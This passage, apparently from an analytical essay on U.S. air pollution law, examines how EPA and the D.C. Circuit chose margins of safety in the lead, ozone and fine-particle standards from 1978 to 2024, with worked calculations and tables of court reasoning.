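The 12 micrograms wasn't cautious either. In most of the studies EPA reviewed, children's average blood lead was above 25. The agency conceded that lead from other sources alone might put children above its target in many places, but a higher figure would have produced an exceptionally strict air standard without reducing lead from the main source. Aiming to keep 99.5 percent of children below 30 did add protection. EPA also considered a target average of 16.7, which would have kept 98.7 percent below 30, and the same calculation would then have given a standard of 2.35.

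### The lead industry's case

The Lead Industries Association, which represented most of the country's lead producers and commercial users, challenged the standard together with St. Joe Minerals, a mining company. St. Joe argued that EPA should consider cost and feasibility when it set the margin, and the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument. The association argued that Congress had allowed EPA to protect people only from effects known to be "clearly harmful", because it feared the economic damage that strict standards might do. The association did not consider a build-up of protoporphyrin without symptoms to be clearly harmful.

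In *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA*, Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright (1980) found no such limit in the statute or its history. Congress had told the Administrator to use his judgment and add a margin of safety, which would make little sense if he could act only on proven harm. Wright read the margin as covering effects that research had not yet uncovered and "effects whose medical significance is a matter of disagreement". Congress had asked the Administrator to prevent harm, and he could not do that if he waited for doctors to agree.

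The association also emphasized the word "subclinical". Wright replied that the word means doctors detect an effect by a laboratory test instead of an examination, not that the effect is harmless. The Center for Disease Control already used the same blood test to find children who needed medical attention. The association's experts disagreed, but the judges declined to choose between two sets of experts when the record reasonably supported EPA.

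The companies' other main argument was that Congress had written "margin", not "margins", but EPA had added caution four times: in the safe level of 30, the 99.5 percent, the 12 micrograms from other sources and the ratio of 2. St. Joe wanted the agency to find the highest level of lead in air that protects health and then subtract one margin from it. EPA answered that it had added a margin only in the first two steps, and that in the other two it had made scientific judgments on conflicting evidence.

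St. Joe's method has the advantage that anyone can see how large the margin is. EPA had considered the method and decided that it didn't suit a pollutant that reaches children by so many routes. EPA added that no single percentage could describe the margin, since a child with 10 micrograms of lead in the blood is further from danger than a child with 25. Wright held that the Clean Air Act required neither method, and that Congress had left the choice to the Administrator as a matter of policy.

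This followed from how the court saw its own task. Judges can check a finding of fact against the evidence. But when the science is inconclusive, the Administrator has to decide how much risk to take with people's health, and no study can prove that decision right or wrong. Wright therefore required EPA to support its facts with evidence in the record and to identify and explain its policy choices.

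The weakness of this approach is that a court can find each step reasonable without asking how much caution the steps add up to. The lead standard gives grounds for suspicion. In its 1977 proposal, EPA took 15 micrograms as the threshold for the protoporphyrin build-up and made it the target average. In the final rule, it raised the safe level to 30, used a different statistical method, and again arrived at a target of 15. The association argued that EPA had chosen the number in advance. The judges rejected this argument, partly because the association's own experts had recommended the new method, and found that comments on the proposal had persuaded EPA to rethink its analysis. The judges may well be right, but an official who can adjust four inputs can usually reach a preferred number using inputs that each look defensible.

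### Measuring a margin from a range

Ozone comes almost entirely from outdoor air, so EPA could compare the standard directly with the concentrations that harm people. An expert panel advised the agency that short exposures to 0.15 to 0.25 parts per million might impair the lungs of sensitive people, and recommended keeping the existing standard of 0.08. EPA proposed raising it to 0.10 in 1978 and settled on 0.12 in 1979, although it still believed that harm most probably began between 0.15 and 0.25.

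All three numbers are below 0.15, and they differ only in the size of the margin. The oil industry's trade association said nobody had proved harm below 0.25 and that 0.12 was too strict. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said the margin was too small. The D.C. Circuit rejected both challenges in *American Petroleum Institute v. Costle* (1981), citing several studies that had found effects at 0.15 and above. EPA had admitted that it could not identify a clear threshold with certainty, but the judges considered it enough that the Administrator had acknowledged the uncertainty and made a rational judgment.

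The margin of 0.03 is the gap between the standard and 0.15, the bottom of the range in which EPA thought harm most likely to begin, given the studies available in 1979. The textbook method also sets the standard below a threshold, but 0.15 was not an established threshold. It had the same weakness as Middleton's lowest observed effect, because new experiments could shrink or eliminate the margin.

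The court has since said more openly that an adequate margin depends on policy. In the D.C. Circuit's *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), Mississippi argued that only one standard can be "requisite" at any time, so EPA could not tighten the ozone standard without showing why the old one no longer sufficed. The judges answered that Mississippi was assuming scientific certainty "in an area actually governed by policy-driven approaches to uncertain science". They wrote that deciding on an adequate margin may require a judgment about acceptable risk, and that a new Administrator may judge differently from the last.

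### Lead without a safe level

When EPA (1978) announced the first lead standard, its Administrator, Douglas Costle, warned that even low levels of lead might do more harm than anyone had thought. At the time, researchers had not shown learning deficits in children with less than 50 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so a safe level of 30 seemed to leave an ample margin. Later studies found such deficits below 10, which confirmed Costle's warning and showed that the margin was much too small.

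EPA reviewed about 6,000 studies and concluded in 2008 that "there is now no recognized safe level" of lead in children's blood. The 1978 method started from a safe level, so it could no longer work. According to Rogers (2010) in *Coalition of Battery Recyclers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency*, EPA instead asked how many IQ points children lose to lead from the air and how large a loss to prevent.

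The calculation had three inputs. EPA estimated that each additional microgram of lead per cubic metre of air raises children's blood lead by 5 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and it used 7. It assumed a loss of 1.75 IQ points for each microgram per decilitre, the median result from four groups of children whose blood lead was closest to that of American children. It chose 2 IQ points as the loss to allow. Dividing 2 by 7 and then by 1.75 gives 0.16 micrograms per cubic metre, and EPA set the standard at 0.15, a tenth of the old one.

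The choice of 2 points largely takes the place of the missing threshold. EPA's scientific advisers on CASAC had called a loss of 1 to 2 points across a population "highly significant" and said EPA should prevent it. If EPA had allowed a loss of only 1 point, the same arithmetic would have given a standard of 0.08. The scientific inputs matter almost as much. If the allowed loss stays at 2 points, changing the blood lead increase from 7 to 5 gives a standard of 0.23, and changing it to 10 gives 0.11.

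Battery recyclers and a lead company, Doe Run, objected that a loss of 2 IQ points is too small to detect. An IQ test has a measurement error of 3 to 4 points, so no doctor could find such a loss in an individual child. Rogers answered that they had confused the risk to an individual with the risk to a population. If IQ scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, 2.3 percent of children score below 70. If everyone's score falls by 2 points, that share rises to 3.1 percent, an increase of about a third, while the share above 130 falls from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. The American Thoracic Society applied the same reasoning to small losses of lung function.

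The companies also argued that the standard was stricter than necessary to protect young children as a whole. EPA had designed it for children who live near smelters and other sources and breathe air at the limit. Rogers held that the law allows EPA to protect such a group. This choice probably supplies most of the margin of safety, which is hard to find elsewhere in the standard. The figures of 7 and 1.75 are both middle values, and the average child in the group would still lose about 1.8 points at the limit of 0.15 micrograms. Most other children breathe much less lead and would lose less.

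*DC Circuit upholds air pollution standards for lead* (2010), a post on the law professors' blog Legal Planet, described the ruling as confirmation that the court will uphold a standard if EPA "seriously grappled with the uncertainties". EPA had cited the views of CASAC, pediatricians and state health agencies, which was enough to defend the standard against a claim that it was too strict. The judges did not ask it to prove that 2 points was the right loss to allow. A challenger who wanted a stricter standard could have asked why EPA stopped at 2 when its advisers wanted it to prevent losses of 1 to 2, but nobody brought that case.

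### "Safe" in the vinyl chloride case

Congress called for an "ample" margin of safety for hazardous pollutants, including vinyl chloride, a gas that factories use to make plastic and that causes liver cancer. EPA knew of no safe exposure to it. The agency reasoned that a safe limit would be zero, which would close factories, so it required the best available pollution controls instead. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued, arguing that EPA had to ban emissions if it could not find a safe level above zero.

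In 1987 the full D.C. Circuit rejected both positions. Adler notes that the court refused to require a standard that would do no harm. It also refused to let EPA base the limit from the start on what factories could afford. The Administrator first had to decide what level of emissions was "safe", based only on health. He could then lower the limit further to provide the ample margin, and could consider cost and feasibility in doing so.

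This plan works only if "safe" doesn't mean free of risk. The judges relied on a 1980 Supreme Court decision about benzene in workplaces, in which the justices reasoned that an activity is unsafe when its risk is significant. They noted that people don't call driving or breathing city air unsafe, although both carry some risk. The vinyl chloride judges also doubted that anyone could know the risk at very low exposures. EPA could estimate it only by drawing a straight line down from higher exposures, and Rogers quotes the judges as seeing "no particular reason" to think such a line accurate. The Administrator had to decide what risk was acceptable and then add a margin in case he had underestimated the risk.

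The vinyl chloride approach sets a safe level first and adds a margin afterwards, which is close to the order St. Joe had wanted for lead. The agency must state the risk it accepts before anyone discusses the cost of reducing it. The air standards differ because EPA can't consider cost at any stage and may add caution at whichever step it chooses.

In a 1989 rule on benzene emissions, EPA presumed a risk acceptable if the most exposed person, breathing the pollutant for a lifetime, had no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting cancer from it. Other health evidence could outweigh that presumption. To provide an ample margin of safety, EPA then aimed to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million, taking cost and feasibility into account. Congress referred to this rule when it rewrote the Clean Air Act's section on hazardous pollutants in 1990, and EPA has used this risk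 range since.

These figures can't be applied directly to fine particles. Roughly 5 in 100 Medicare enrollees die each year, and Di and colleagues' results imply 0.7 percent more deaths for each additional microgram of PM2.5. That is between 3 and 4 extra deaths per 10,000 people in one year, more than is presumed acceptable over a lifetime under the cancer rule. The comparison with cancer is rough because some of those people may have died only a little earlier. But even a much smaller estimate would put the standard at a fraction of a microgram, below the cleanest air in the cohort studies.

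## Picking a number for ozone

Researchers can test ozone on volunteers in a chamber, which they can't do with lead and children. These experiments have identified concentrations at which healthy people react, though they have never established a safe level for EPA to use. Since 1997, each Administrator has started from those concentrations and decided how far below them, if at all, to set the standard.

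### What happens in an ozone chamber

In a typical experiment, healthy young adults breathe ozone for 6.6 hours. They exercise moderately for much of that time, because people who breathe harder take in more of the gas. Before and after, the researchers measure how much air each volunteer can force out of the lungs in one second. The volunteers also spend a session breathing filtered air, which lets the researchers separate the effect of ozone from that of a long, tiring day.

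Ozone reacts with the fluid that lines the airways. Antioxidants in the fluid neutralise some of the ozone, but a large enough dose overwhelms them. The products of the reaction then inflame the tissue and set off nerve reflexes that reduce how much air a person can blow out.

EPA writes its ozone standards in parts per million, so a standard of 0.08 means 80 parts per billion (ppb). When EPA (2015) last tightened the standard, it reported that about 25 percent of volunteers lost more than a tenth of their lung function at 80 ppb, with individual studies ranging from 17 to 29 percent. At 60 ppb, about 10 percent did, with studies ranging from 3 to 20 percent.

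The average volunteer lost much less at 60 ppb, from 1.8 to 3.6 percent depending on the study and 2.7 percent across all of them. Even with an average this small, a few people may react strongly. If nine people in ten lost 1.5 percent and the tenth lost 13.5, the average would also be 2.7. The strong reactions are probably not due to chance, because a volunteer who reacts strongly once tends to do so again months later.

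EPA counted losses above 10 percent because the American Thoracic Society regards a loss of that size as abnormal. A lower cutoff would also have included ordinary variation, since some volunteers in one study lost 5 to 10 percent after breathing filtered air.

That study, which Schelegle and colleagues published in 2009, filled a gap between 60 and 80 ppb. The researchers aimed for 70 ppb, and the air in the chamber averaged 72. Lung function fell by about 6 percent on average, and the volunteers reported more respiratory symptoms than they did in filtered air. No experiment had found a statistically significant rise in symptoms at 60 ppb, but researchers had found inflammation at that level, with white blood cells moving into the airways. Nobody had looked for inflammation at a lower concentration.

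### Why the experiments can't identify a safe level

An experiment with 30 volunteers can't rule out a rare reaction to ozone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one healthy adult in 50, or millions of Americans, reacts badly to 50 ppb. The chance that a group of 30 includes no such person is 0.98 to the 30th power, or 55 percent. If one in ten reacted, the chance of missing them all would be only 4 percent.

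Most volunteers are also young and healthy, while children and people with asthma reacted more strongly in other studies. If healthy adults lose lung function at 80 ppb, EPA can be confident that 80 ppb is too high for a child with asthma, but finding no loss in those adults at 50 ppb is little evidence that 50 ppb is safe for the child.

EPA saw no threshold in the chamber results. The average loss of lung function rose smoothly between 40 and 120 ppb. But EPA's model for predicting how many people would lose more than 10 percent of their lung function assumed a threshold, a dose of ozone below which nothing happens to the lungs. CASAC called the model scientifically and biologically defensible. The smooth curve and the threshold are compatible because dose depends on how hard and how long someone breathes as well as on the concentration. A runner reaches a given dose at a lower concentration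 than someone sitting still, so even if the threshold is real, it doesn't give EPA one safe concentration to write into a standard.

### 80 ppb in 1997

In 1997, EPA switched its ozone standard from a one-hour to an eight-hour average and set the level at 80 ppb. The switch followed chamber experiments lasting six to eight hours, in which people reacted to lower concentrations, and during gentler exercise, than in one-hour experiments.

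CASAC's members disagreed about the level, though none of them wanted it below 80 ppb. EPA stopped there mainly because nobody had tested people at lower concentrations, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that reason in 2002. EPA therefore set the standard at the lowest concentration tested, with no margin below it. It also rounded readings to the nearest 10 ppb, so an area could pass at up to 84 ppb, slightly above the concentration at which volunteers had reacted.

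The current form of the standard dates from the same year. Under the old form, EPA counted the days above the limit, so a day at 121 ppb counted the same as a day at 180 ppb. EPA now takes the highest eight-hour average for each day, then averages the fourth-highest of these from each year over three years. A very bad day raises the result more than a slightly bad one, which suits a pollutant whose effects grow steadily with concentration.

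EPA compared forms of the standard that used anything from the second-highest to the fifth-highest day. It rejected the fifth because it would allow more days above the limit. It rejected the stricter forms because it didn't understand well enough how much extra protection they would give. In 2008 it also rejected a percentile, because ignoring the worst 2 percent of days would excuse three days in a place with a 150-day ozone season and seven in a place where the season lasts all year.

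The choice of the fourth-highest day affects health. If a monitor's fourth-highest readings in three years are 74, 68 and 67 ppb, the average is just under 70 and the area would meet a standard of 70, even though it had at least four days at 74 or higher in the first year.

### Why EPA stopped at 75 ppb in 2008

By the next review, researchers had tested ozone at concentrations below 80 ppb. William Adams published two studies, in 2002 and 2006, each with 30 volunteers. He tested 80 and 60 ppb but nothing in between. At 60 ppb, a few volunteers lost at least 10 percent of their lung function. The count depends on how the loss is measured, but it is never higher than six.

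Adams concluded that the average loss of lung function at 60 ppb was not statistically significant. EPA reanalysed his 2006 data with a different statistical model, comparing long exposure to ozone with long exposure to filtered air, and found that the loss was significant. The agency also had more than 250 population studies, some of which linked ozone to illness at concentrations well below 75 ppb.

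CASAC's 23-member ozone panel agreed unanimously that there was "no scientific justification" for keeping the limit at 80, and recommended a level between 60 and 70. EPA proposed a range of 70 to 75, and the Administrator, Stephen Johnson, chose 75.

Johnson took 80 ppb as the lowest concentration with considerable evidence of harm in healthy people, so the standard had to be "appreciably below" it. He argued that a standard below 75 ppb would protect people significantly more only if they were at risk from concentrations well below those in the main experiments, and if ozone itself caused the illnesses that population studies had linked to it at those low levels. He was "not prepared to make these assumptions".

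EPA doubted the evidence at low concentrations because it couldn't be sure that ozone, rather than the other pollutants mixed with it, caused the illnesses. The agency had also modelled how many people would be exposed and fall ill under different standards. CASAC noted that the model predicted health benefits down to 64 ppb, the lowest level EPA had tried. But EPA gave those predictions little weight because they relied on the same data.

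The weak point is that Johnson used uncertainty as a reason to go no lower, when Congress had asked for a margin of safety partly to guard against harms that science had not yet established. His defenders can reply that he had to stop somewhere. Some uncertain harm remains below 70 ppb, and below 60, so an Administrator who acted on every possible harm would end up at zero. That explains why EPA may stop above zero, but not why 75 is a better place to stop than 70.

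### How the D.C. Circuit upheld 75

Mississippi and several industry groups sued because they thought 75 ppb was too strict, while other states, New York City, and health and environmental groups sued because they thought it was too lax. In its 2013 *Mississippi* decision, the D.C. Circuit rejected both challenges to the primary standard but sent the secondary standard back to EPA. The judges compared the agency's position to Goldilocks and the three bears, but said they could review only whether its decision was rational and couldn't demand that it get the level "just right".

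Both sides used the Adams studies. Mississippi complained that EPA had contradicted Adams about his own data. The judges answered that the Clean Air Act lets the agency analyze a study's data to answer its own questions, and that they would not "referee battles among experts". The health groups argued that the results at 60 ppb required a lower standard. EPA replied that 30 volunteers were too few to represent the population, and the court agreed that the agency could treat those results as inconclusive. One CASAC adviser had called the number of data points "pitiful", and another had warned that the losses might be normal variation.

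A small sample, however, can understate the share of people who react as well as overstate it. If six of 30 volunteers react, the true share among similar people could plausibly be from 8 to 39 percent. EPA could reasonably say that it didn't know the share, but not knowing isn't a reason to think the share is low.

The health groups also argued that even if EPA ignored the evidence at 60 ppb, harm to healthy adults at 80 ppb required a margin larger than 5 ppb. EPA's *Final Brief for Respondent* (2012) answered that the agency had provided the margin by erring on the side of caution. The judges noted that EPA had considered children, asthmatics and other sensitive groups throughout. They said they had rarely found that EPA failed to build in a margin, and never because of their own view of how large it should be. They concluded that the challengers had given them no reason to doubt that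 75 ppb was "appreciably below" 80.

The judges applied a very light test. They checked that EPA had considered sensitive people and left some margin below 80 ppb, but they didn't ask whether the margin was wide enough to protect those people. EPA had accepted that people with asthma react at lower concentrations than healthy adults, so the 5 ppb margin had to cover that difference as well as any unknown harms. The judges cited no estimate of the difference's size.

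EPA came closest to losing over its departure from CASAC's advice. The judges said that if CASAC had concluded as a matter of science that ozone was likely to cause adverse effects at 70 ppb, EPA would have had to give a scientific reason for disagreeing. A general reference to uncertainty would have been "unacceptable". But CASAC had never explained whether it chose 70 as its upper limit because it expected harm there or because it wanted a comfortable margin. Because CASAC had made no clear scientific finding, EPA could rely on its own policy judgment.

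### From benchmark to standard in 2015

The new experiment at 72 ppb mattered in the next review because that concentration was below the standard of 75. In 2013 about 99 million Americans lived in counties with ozone above that standard. CASAC again recommended a range of 60 to 70, but this time it wrote that the scientific evidence supported the whole range and that the choice within it was a policy judgment. It then advised EPA to set the standard below 70, because at 70 there was "substantial scientific certainty of a variety of adverse effects".

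The Administrator, Gina McCarthy, proposed a level between 65 and 70 ppb and chose 70. She started with three benchmarks of 80, 70 and 60 ppb from the chamber experiments. At about 70, volunteers lost lung function and had symptoms, a combination that the American Thoracic Society counts as adverse. At 60, they lost lung function without a significant rise in symptoms, so McCarthy didn't classify the loss as adverse. She still counted exposures at 60 to check that the standard gave substantial protection against them.

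Under a 70 ppb standard, how much ozone people breathe depends on where they are and what they are doing. On a high-ozone afternoon, most children are indoors or sitting still, and only those active outside are exposed much as the chamber volunteers were. EPA therefore simulated people's movements and breathing in a set of cities. It adjusted each city's modeled ozone levels until they just met a possible standard, using the fourth-highest-day form, and then counted "exposures of concern", the times people breathed ozone at or above a benchmark while breathing hard.

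McCarthy focused on children with two or more exposures of concern in a year. The simulation could show who breathed a given concentration but not who suffered an adverse effect, so she used repeated exposures to judge the potential for harm. The table gives the results for a standard of 70 ppb, as the D.C. Circuit (2019) summarised them in *Murray Energy Corporation v. EPA*.

| Benchmark | What happened to volunteers | Children with two or more exposures under a standard of 70 ppb |
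|---|---|---|
| 80 ppb | About a quarter lost more than 10 percent of lung function | None |
| 70 ppb | Average loss of about 6 percent at 72 ppb, with symptoms | Almost none, even in the worst city and year |
| 60 ppb | About a tenth lost more than 10 percent, with no significant rise in symptoms | Less than 1 to about 4 percent, depending on the city |

McCarthy concluded that 70 ppb protected public health with an adequate margin of safety. The standard is only 2 ppb below the 72 ppb at which volunteers had symptoms, so the margin lies in how seldom the simulated children breathed that much ozone while active. EPA could therefore accept CASAC's finding of harm at 70 ppb and still set the standard there.

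A different Administrator could have used the same simulation to justify a standard of 65, however. Four percent of the children in a city with 500,000 of them is 20,000, and the lower standard would have left fewer children above the 60 ppb benchmark. McCarthy's choice of 70 depended on her judgments that a loss of lung function without symptoms is not clearly adverse and that protecting 96 percent or more of children from repeating it is enough.

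Counting only exposures at high concentrations also makes cuts in nitrogen oxides look more beneficial. These gases, which come from engines and power plants, help to form ozone downwind but can destroy it near their source. In EPA's air quality models, cutting them lowers ozone on the worst days but can raise it slightly in city centres on low-ozone days. Those increases cancel part of the gain if deaths rise in a straight line with ozone, as Bell and colleagues estimated, but not if only high exposures matter. The choice between experiments and population studies therefore affects how beneficial a tighter standard appears, as well as where EPA sets it.

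### Both sides attack 70 ppb

Oil and gas companies and several states argued in *Murray* that EPA had not adequately explained why it abandoned 75 ppb. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument because it had already held in *Mississippi* that an earlier standard is not presumed correct. The states also challenged the Schelegle study. The court replied that EPA had relied on many experiments, and that other evidence showed substantial effects at levels as low as 60 ppb.

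The environmental groups had stronger arguments. They objected to the standard's form, which lets an area exceed 70 ppb several times a year and still comply. They also pointed to EPA data suggesting that 18,000 children would have repeated exposures at or above 70 ppb in the worst city and year. The judges answered that EPA had simulated the standard with its form included, so the exposure counts already accounted for days above 70 ppb. As for the 18,000 children, the law doesn't require a standard for a nonthreshold pollutant to produce zero risk.

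The way EPA presents its results matters a lot, because "virtually eliminate" and "18,000 children" describe the same simulation. In a large enough city, a very small percentage is still a large number of children, and the Clean Air Act doesn't say whether the Administrator should look at the percentage or the number.

The groups also relied on CASAC's statement about adverse effects at 70 ppb. The *Mississippi* judges had said that a statement much like this would oblige EPA to give a scientific answer. But CASAC had included 70 ppb in the range it considered scientifically supported, and had labelled its advice to go lower as policy. The court held that EPA could reject policy advice, and that McCarthy had explained why 70 ppb would still give substantial protection. CASAC's advice had carried less weight in 2008 because the panel didn't separate science from policy. When the panel did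 so in 2015, the court relied on the distinction to uphold the highest level in its range. CASAC would probably have constrained EPA more by leaving 70 ppb out of the range.

The last argument concerned the meaning of "adverse". In 2008 EPA had said that a 10 percent loss of lung function should count as adverse for sensitive people, and two newer studies had found losses of that size in some volunteers at 60 to 63 ppb. In 2015 EPA instead relied on the American Thoracic Society's test, which counts a reversible loss as adverse only if it comes with symptoms. The judges held that EPA could change its test if it explained why. EPA had explained that it didn't know whether a brief loss by itself raises a population's risk of illness, and that CASAC had given only a conditional view on whether the losses at 60 ppb were adverse.

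The new test is not well suited to protecting sensitive people. Healthy volunteers had no significant rise in symptoms at 60 ppb, but people with asthma might. EPA itself said more research was needed on how people with asthma respond to concentrations between 40 and 70 ppb. The agency could defend its decision not to call the effect adverse, but it lacked evidence about the people for whom the margin of safety matters most.

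### The 2020 decision and the next review

EPA finished its next review in December 2020 and kept the standard at 70 ppb (EPA, 2020). Some CASAC members agreed that the evidence supported keeping it, while others repeated the earlier panel's concern that 70 ppb might not leave an adequate margin of safety.

EPA opened a new review in August 2023. The Clean Air Act's five-year interval, counted from the 2020 decision, ended in December 2025, but ozone reviews have often taken longer. One ran from September 2000 to March 2008, and the next from September 2008 to October 2015. At that pace, a review that began in 2023 would end around 2030. The limit of 70 ppb applies until an Administrator replaces it.

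## Picking a number for fine particles

Years of exposure to fine particles raise the risk of death. Chamber experiments can't reproduce such long exposure, so EPA bases its annual PM2.5 standard mainly on population studies. EPA hasn't found a threshold in these studies, but each one reports the average concentration its participants breathed. EPA usually lists these averages for the studies it trusts most and sets the standard somewhat below the lowest.

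### Why EPA uses a study's average

A study is most precise near its average exposure, because most participants have exposures close to it. In a study of a million people whose exposures form a bell curve around 10 units, with a standard deviation of 2, about 23,000 people are exposed to less than 6 units, and only about 1,350 to less than 4. If the researchers fit a straight line to the results, the statistical error at any exposure is √(1 + d²) times the error at the average, where d is the distance from the average in standard deviations. The error is 2.2 times as large at 6 units, where d is 2, and 3.2 times as large at 4 units. Researchers who don't assume a straight line get an even larger error at 4 units, because they have to rely on the few people with exposures near that level.

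If the Administrator sets the standard just below the average, air that meets it will be cleaner than the air in which researchers are most confident of harm. It may still be harmful, because the average measures the pollution around the people in the study, not how their bodies respond to it. Suppose a second team repeats the imaginary study after the air has improved to an average of 8 units, and finds the same line. The first study supports a standard a little below 10 and the second a little below 8, although the pollutant is no more dangerous than before.

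Average PM2.5 across the United States fell from 13.5 to 7.6 micrograms per cubic metre in the first two decades of this century, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), in which 25 states ask the Supreme Court to review the current standard. Newer studies therefore tend to have lower average concentrations, so EPA's method tends to produce lower standards, whether or not researchers have learned more about how particles affect the body.

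The method is defensible because it lets an Administrator lower the standard as evidence comes in from cleaner air, and it gives him a reason to stop above zero, which a straight concentration-response curve does not. But where he stops depends on how dirty the air was during the studies and on which studies EPA treats as important. The World Health Organization used the lowest exposures instead of the averages and chose 5 micrograms per cubic metre.

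### From 15 to 12

EPA first set an annual PM2.5 standard in 1997, at 15 micrograms. It kept that level in 2006, but in 2009 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back for a better explanation. At the end of 2012, EPA lowered the standard to 12. By then, population studies had found statistically significant associations with illness and death at concentrations between 12.8 and 14.8 micrograms. The new standard was 0.8 below the bottom of that range. EPA went no lower because it considered the evidence below 12 too uncertain.

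Manufacturers sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the standard in *National Association of Manufacturers v. EPA* (2014). The court had already accepted several air standards that EPA had set somewhat below the lowest average in its key studies. It required only that EPA explain how it weighed the evidence and why the evidence supported a lower standard, and EPA had done so. The court also allowed EPA to pay special attention to people who live near busy roads, a point that became important when EPA next lowered the standard.

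### The decisions of 2020 and 2024

By the next review, researchers had studied cleaner air, but CASAC could not agree on whether to lower the standard. Some members wanted to, citing studies that found harm in places where PM2.5 averaged less than 12 micrograms per cubic meter and others that still found harm after excluding all exposures above 12. The rest thought the link between particles and deaths or serious illness remained too uncertain to justify a change.

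The Administrator, Andrew Wheeler, agreed with the members who wanted to keep 12. He was reluctant to compare a study's average directly with the standard and preferred to consider the studies as a group. He took the averages from American studies that used pollution monitors and averaged them, which gave 13.5. The existing standard was already below that, so he kept it in December 2020.

Michael Regan, who ran EPA under President Biden, instead used the lowest average, 9.3 micrograms, which came from a study published too late for the 2020 review. In March 2024 he set the standard at 9 micrograms.

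| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Andrew Wheeler | Michael Regan |
| CASAC's advice | Split over whether to keep 12 | Unanimous for lowering 12; most members favoured 8 to 10, the others 10 to 11 |
| Anchor | 13.5, the average of the study averages | 9.3, the lowest study average |
| Standard | 12 | 9 |
| Gap between anchor and standard | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Wheeler's standard was much weaker than Regan's because he measured his margin from a much higher anchor. This is true even though his margin, shown in the last row, was five times as large. For a pollutant with no known threshold, the size of a margin means little until the Administrator has justified the anchor.

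Wheeler's anchor, the average of the studies' averages, is hard to justify. If five hypothetical studies found harm at average exposures of 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17 units, the anchor would be 13. A sixth study that found harm in a polluted region with an average of 19 units would raise it to 14. That would give an Administrator who used the anchor grounds for a weaker standard, even though finding harm in dirtier air has no bearing on whether people are safe at 12 units.

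Regan's anchor depends on a single study. If unmeasured smoking or poverty explains the association in the study with the cleanest air, the other studies can't correct the mistake, because EPA uses only the lowest average. New studies can only lower the anchor, unless EPA drops a study from its list. Wheeler's worry about relying too heavily on uncertain studies was therefore reasonable, but averaging the studies was a poor way to deal with it.

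The two men also disagreed about how much weight to give different studies. Regan gave more to "hybrid" studies, such as the large Medicare studies, which estimate pollution with models instead of relying on monitors alone. Hybrid studies include rural people who live far from any monitor and usually breathe cleaner air, which tends to lower a study's average pollution level. Regan considered the models a scientific advance, although their errors are probably largest in those rural areas.

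### How much had the science changed?

Regan gave three reasons for departing from the 2020 decision: new studies, CASAC's unanimous advice and a reassessment of the older evidence. Some of the new studies controlled more thoroughly for confounders. Others were "accountability" studies, which test whether people's health improves after pollution falls. Most of CASAC's members were new since the previous review, but two had served both times. One of them had supported 12 in the previous review but now considered it inadequate.

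The states reply that very little was new. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, EPA added only two studies based on monitors, and only one had an average below 12. EPA listed many of the same uncertainties in 2024 as in 2020 but decided "to place less weight on these uncertainties". The states attribute the change to the election of a new president.

They are probably right that judgment accounted for much of it. In 2020, some CASAC members could already point to harm where the average was below 12, so an Administrator who used the lowest average would have had grounds for a stricter standard then. But Wheeler's decision to keep 12 rested just as much on judgment, because the studies of fairly clean air could not settle how far to trust their results.

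### Why 9 and not 10

A study average covers everyone in the study, including people in the cleaner parts of a city, but an area meets the air standard only if its highest monitor does. EPA found that the highest monitor in an area reads about 15 to 18 percent above the area's average. An average of about 9.3 micrograms, the same as in Regan's key study, therefore corresponds to a reading of 10.7 to 11.0 at the highest monitor.

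The table applies this gap to five possible standards, dividing each by 1.18 and by 1.15 to estimate the average exposure in an area whose highest monitor just meets the standard.

| Standard | Average exposure in an area that just complies | Compared with the study average of 9.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.2 to 10.4 | 0.9 to 1.1 above |
| 11 | 9.3 to 9.6 | Equal, or up to 0.3 above |
| 10 | 8.5 to 8.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 below |
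| 9 | 7.6 to 7.8 | 1.5 to 1.7 below |
| 8 | 6.8 to 7.0 | 2.3 to 2.5 below |

Most of the margin in the current standard therefore comes from its form. The level is only 0.3 below 9.3, but average exposure in an area that just complies is 1.5 to 1.7 below it. Wheeler was right that nobody should compare a study average directly with the standard. But allowing for the difference between them doesn't justify his standard of 12 once EPA accepts the study with an average of 9.3.

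EPA had written that a standard up to 15 to 18 percent above the study averages would generally keep exposures below those with the strongest evidence of harm. This helps the case for a standard of 10 µg/m³. Industry groups cited EPA's reasoning and argued that a standard of 10 would already keep average exposure below 9.3. On that reasoning, a standard of 9 is stricter than necessary.

Regan answered that he also wanted to protect the people who live where pollution is highest. Someone beside the highest monitor breathes roughly what it measures. Under a standard of 10, that could be 10 micrograms year after year, which is more than the average in the key study and more than a standard of 9 would allow. EPA had made a similar choice when it designed the lead standard for children living near smelters instead of for the average child.

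The industry groups compared one average with another, while Regan compared the most exposed residents of an area with the average person in a study. His comparison is more cautious, and the Clean Air Act doesn't specify which one an Administrator must use. His comparison doesn't require a standard of exactly 9, since 8 or 8.5 would also keep the highest monitor below 9.3. Regan chose 9 from the middle of the range that most CASAC members had recommended.

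The form of the standard also slightly reduces this protection. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) explains that the standard applies to a three-year average, so people near a monitor can breathe air well over 9.3 for one of those years while the area still passes. This probably matters less than it would for ozone, because the annual standard is meant to limit harm that builds up over many years. EPA has a separate 24-hour standard for short episodes, which Regan left unchanged.

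### EPA turns against its own rule

States and industry groups challenged the 2024 rule in *Kentucky v. EPA*. According to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on the case, EPA was still defending the rule when it filed its brief in August 2024. It defended the rule again when the judges heard the case that December. Donald Trump returned to the presidency a month later and appointed Lee Zeldin as EPA Administrator.

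In February 2025, EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to put the case on hold. It later told the judges it intended to replace the standard with a new rule. In November it dropped that plan and asked them to strike the standard down instead. EPA now agreed with the challengers that Regan should have completed a thorough review and considered costs.

If the judges had agreed, EPA could have weakened the standard without the steps that rulemaking requires, which are taking public comments, answering CASAC and justifying a new level. Vargas describes the request as part of a wider effort by the administration to have courts remove rules that it would otherwise have to repeal through rulemaking. Going to court also meant that Zeldin never had to explain why the study with an average of 9.3 should count for less.

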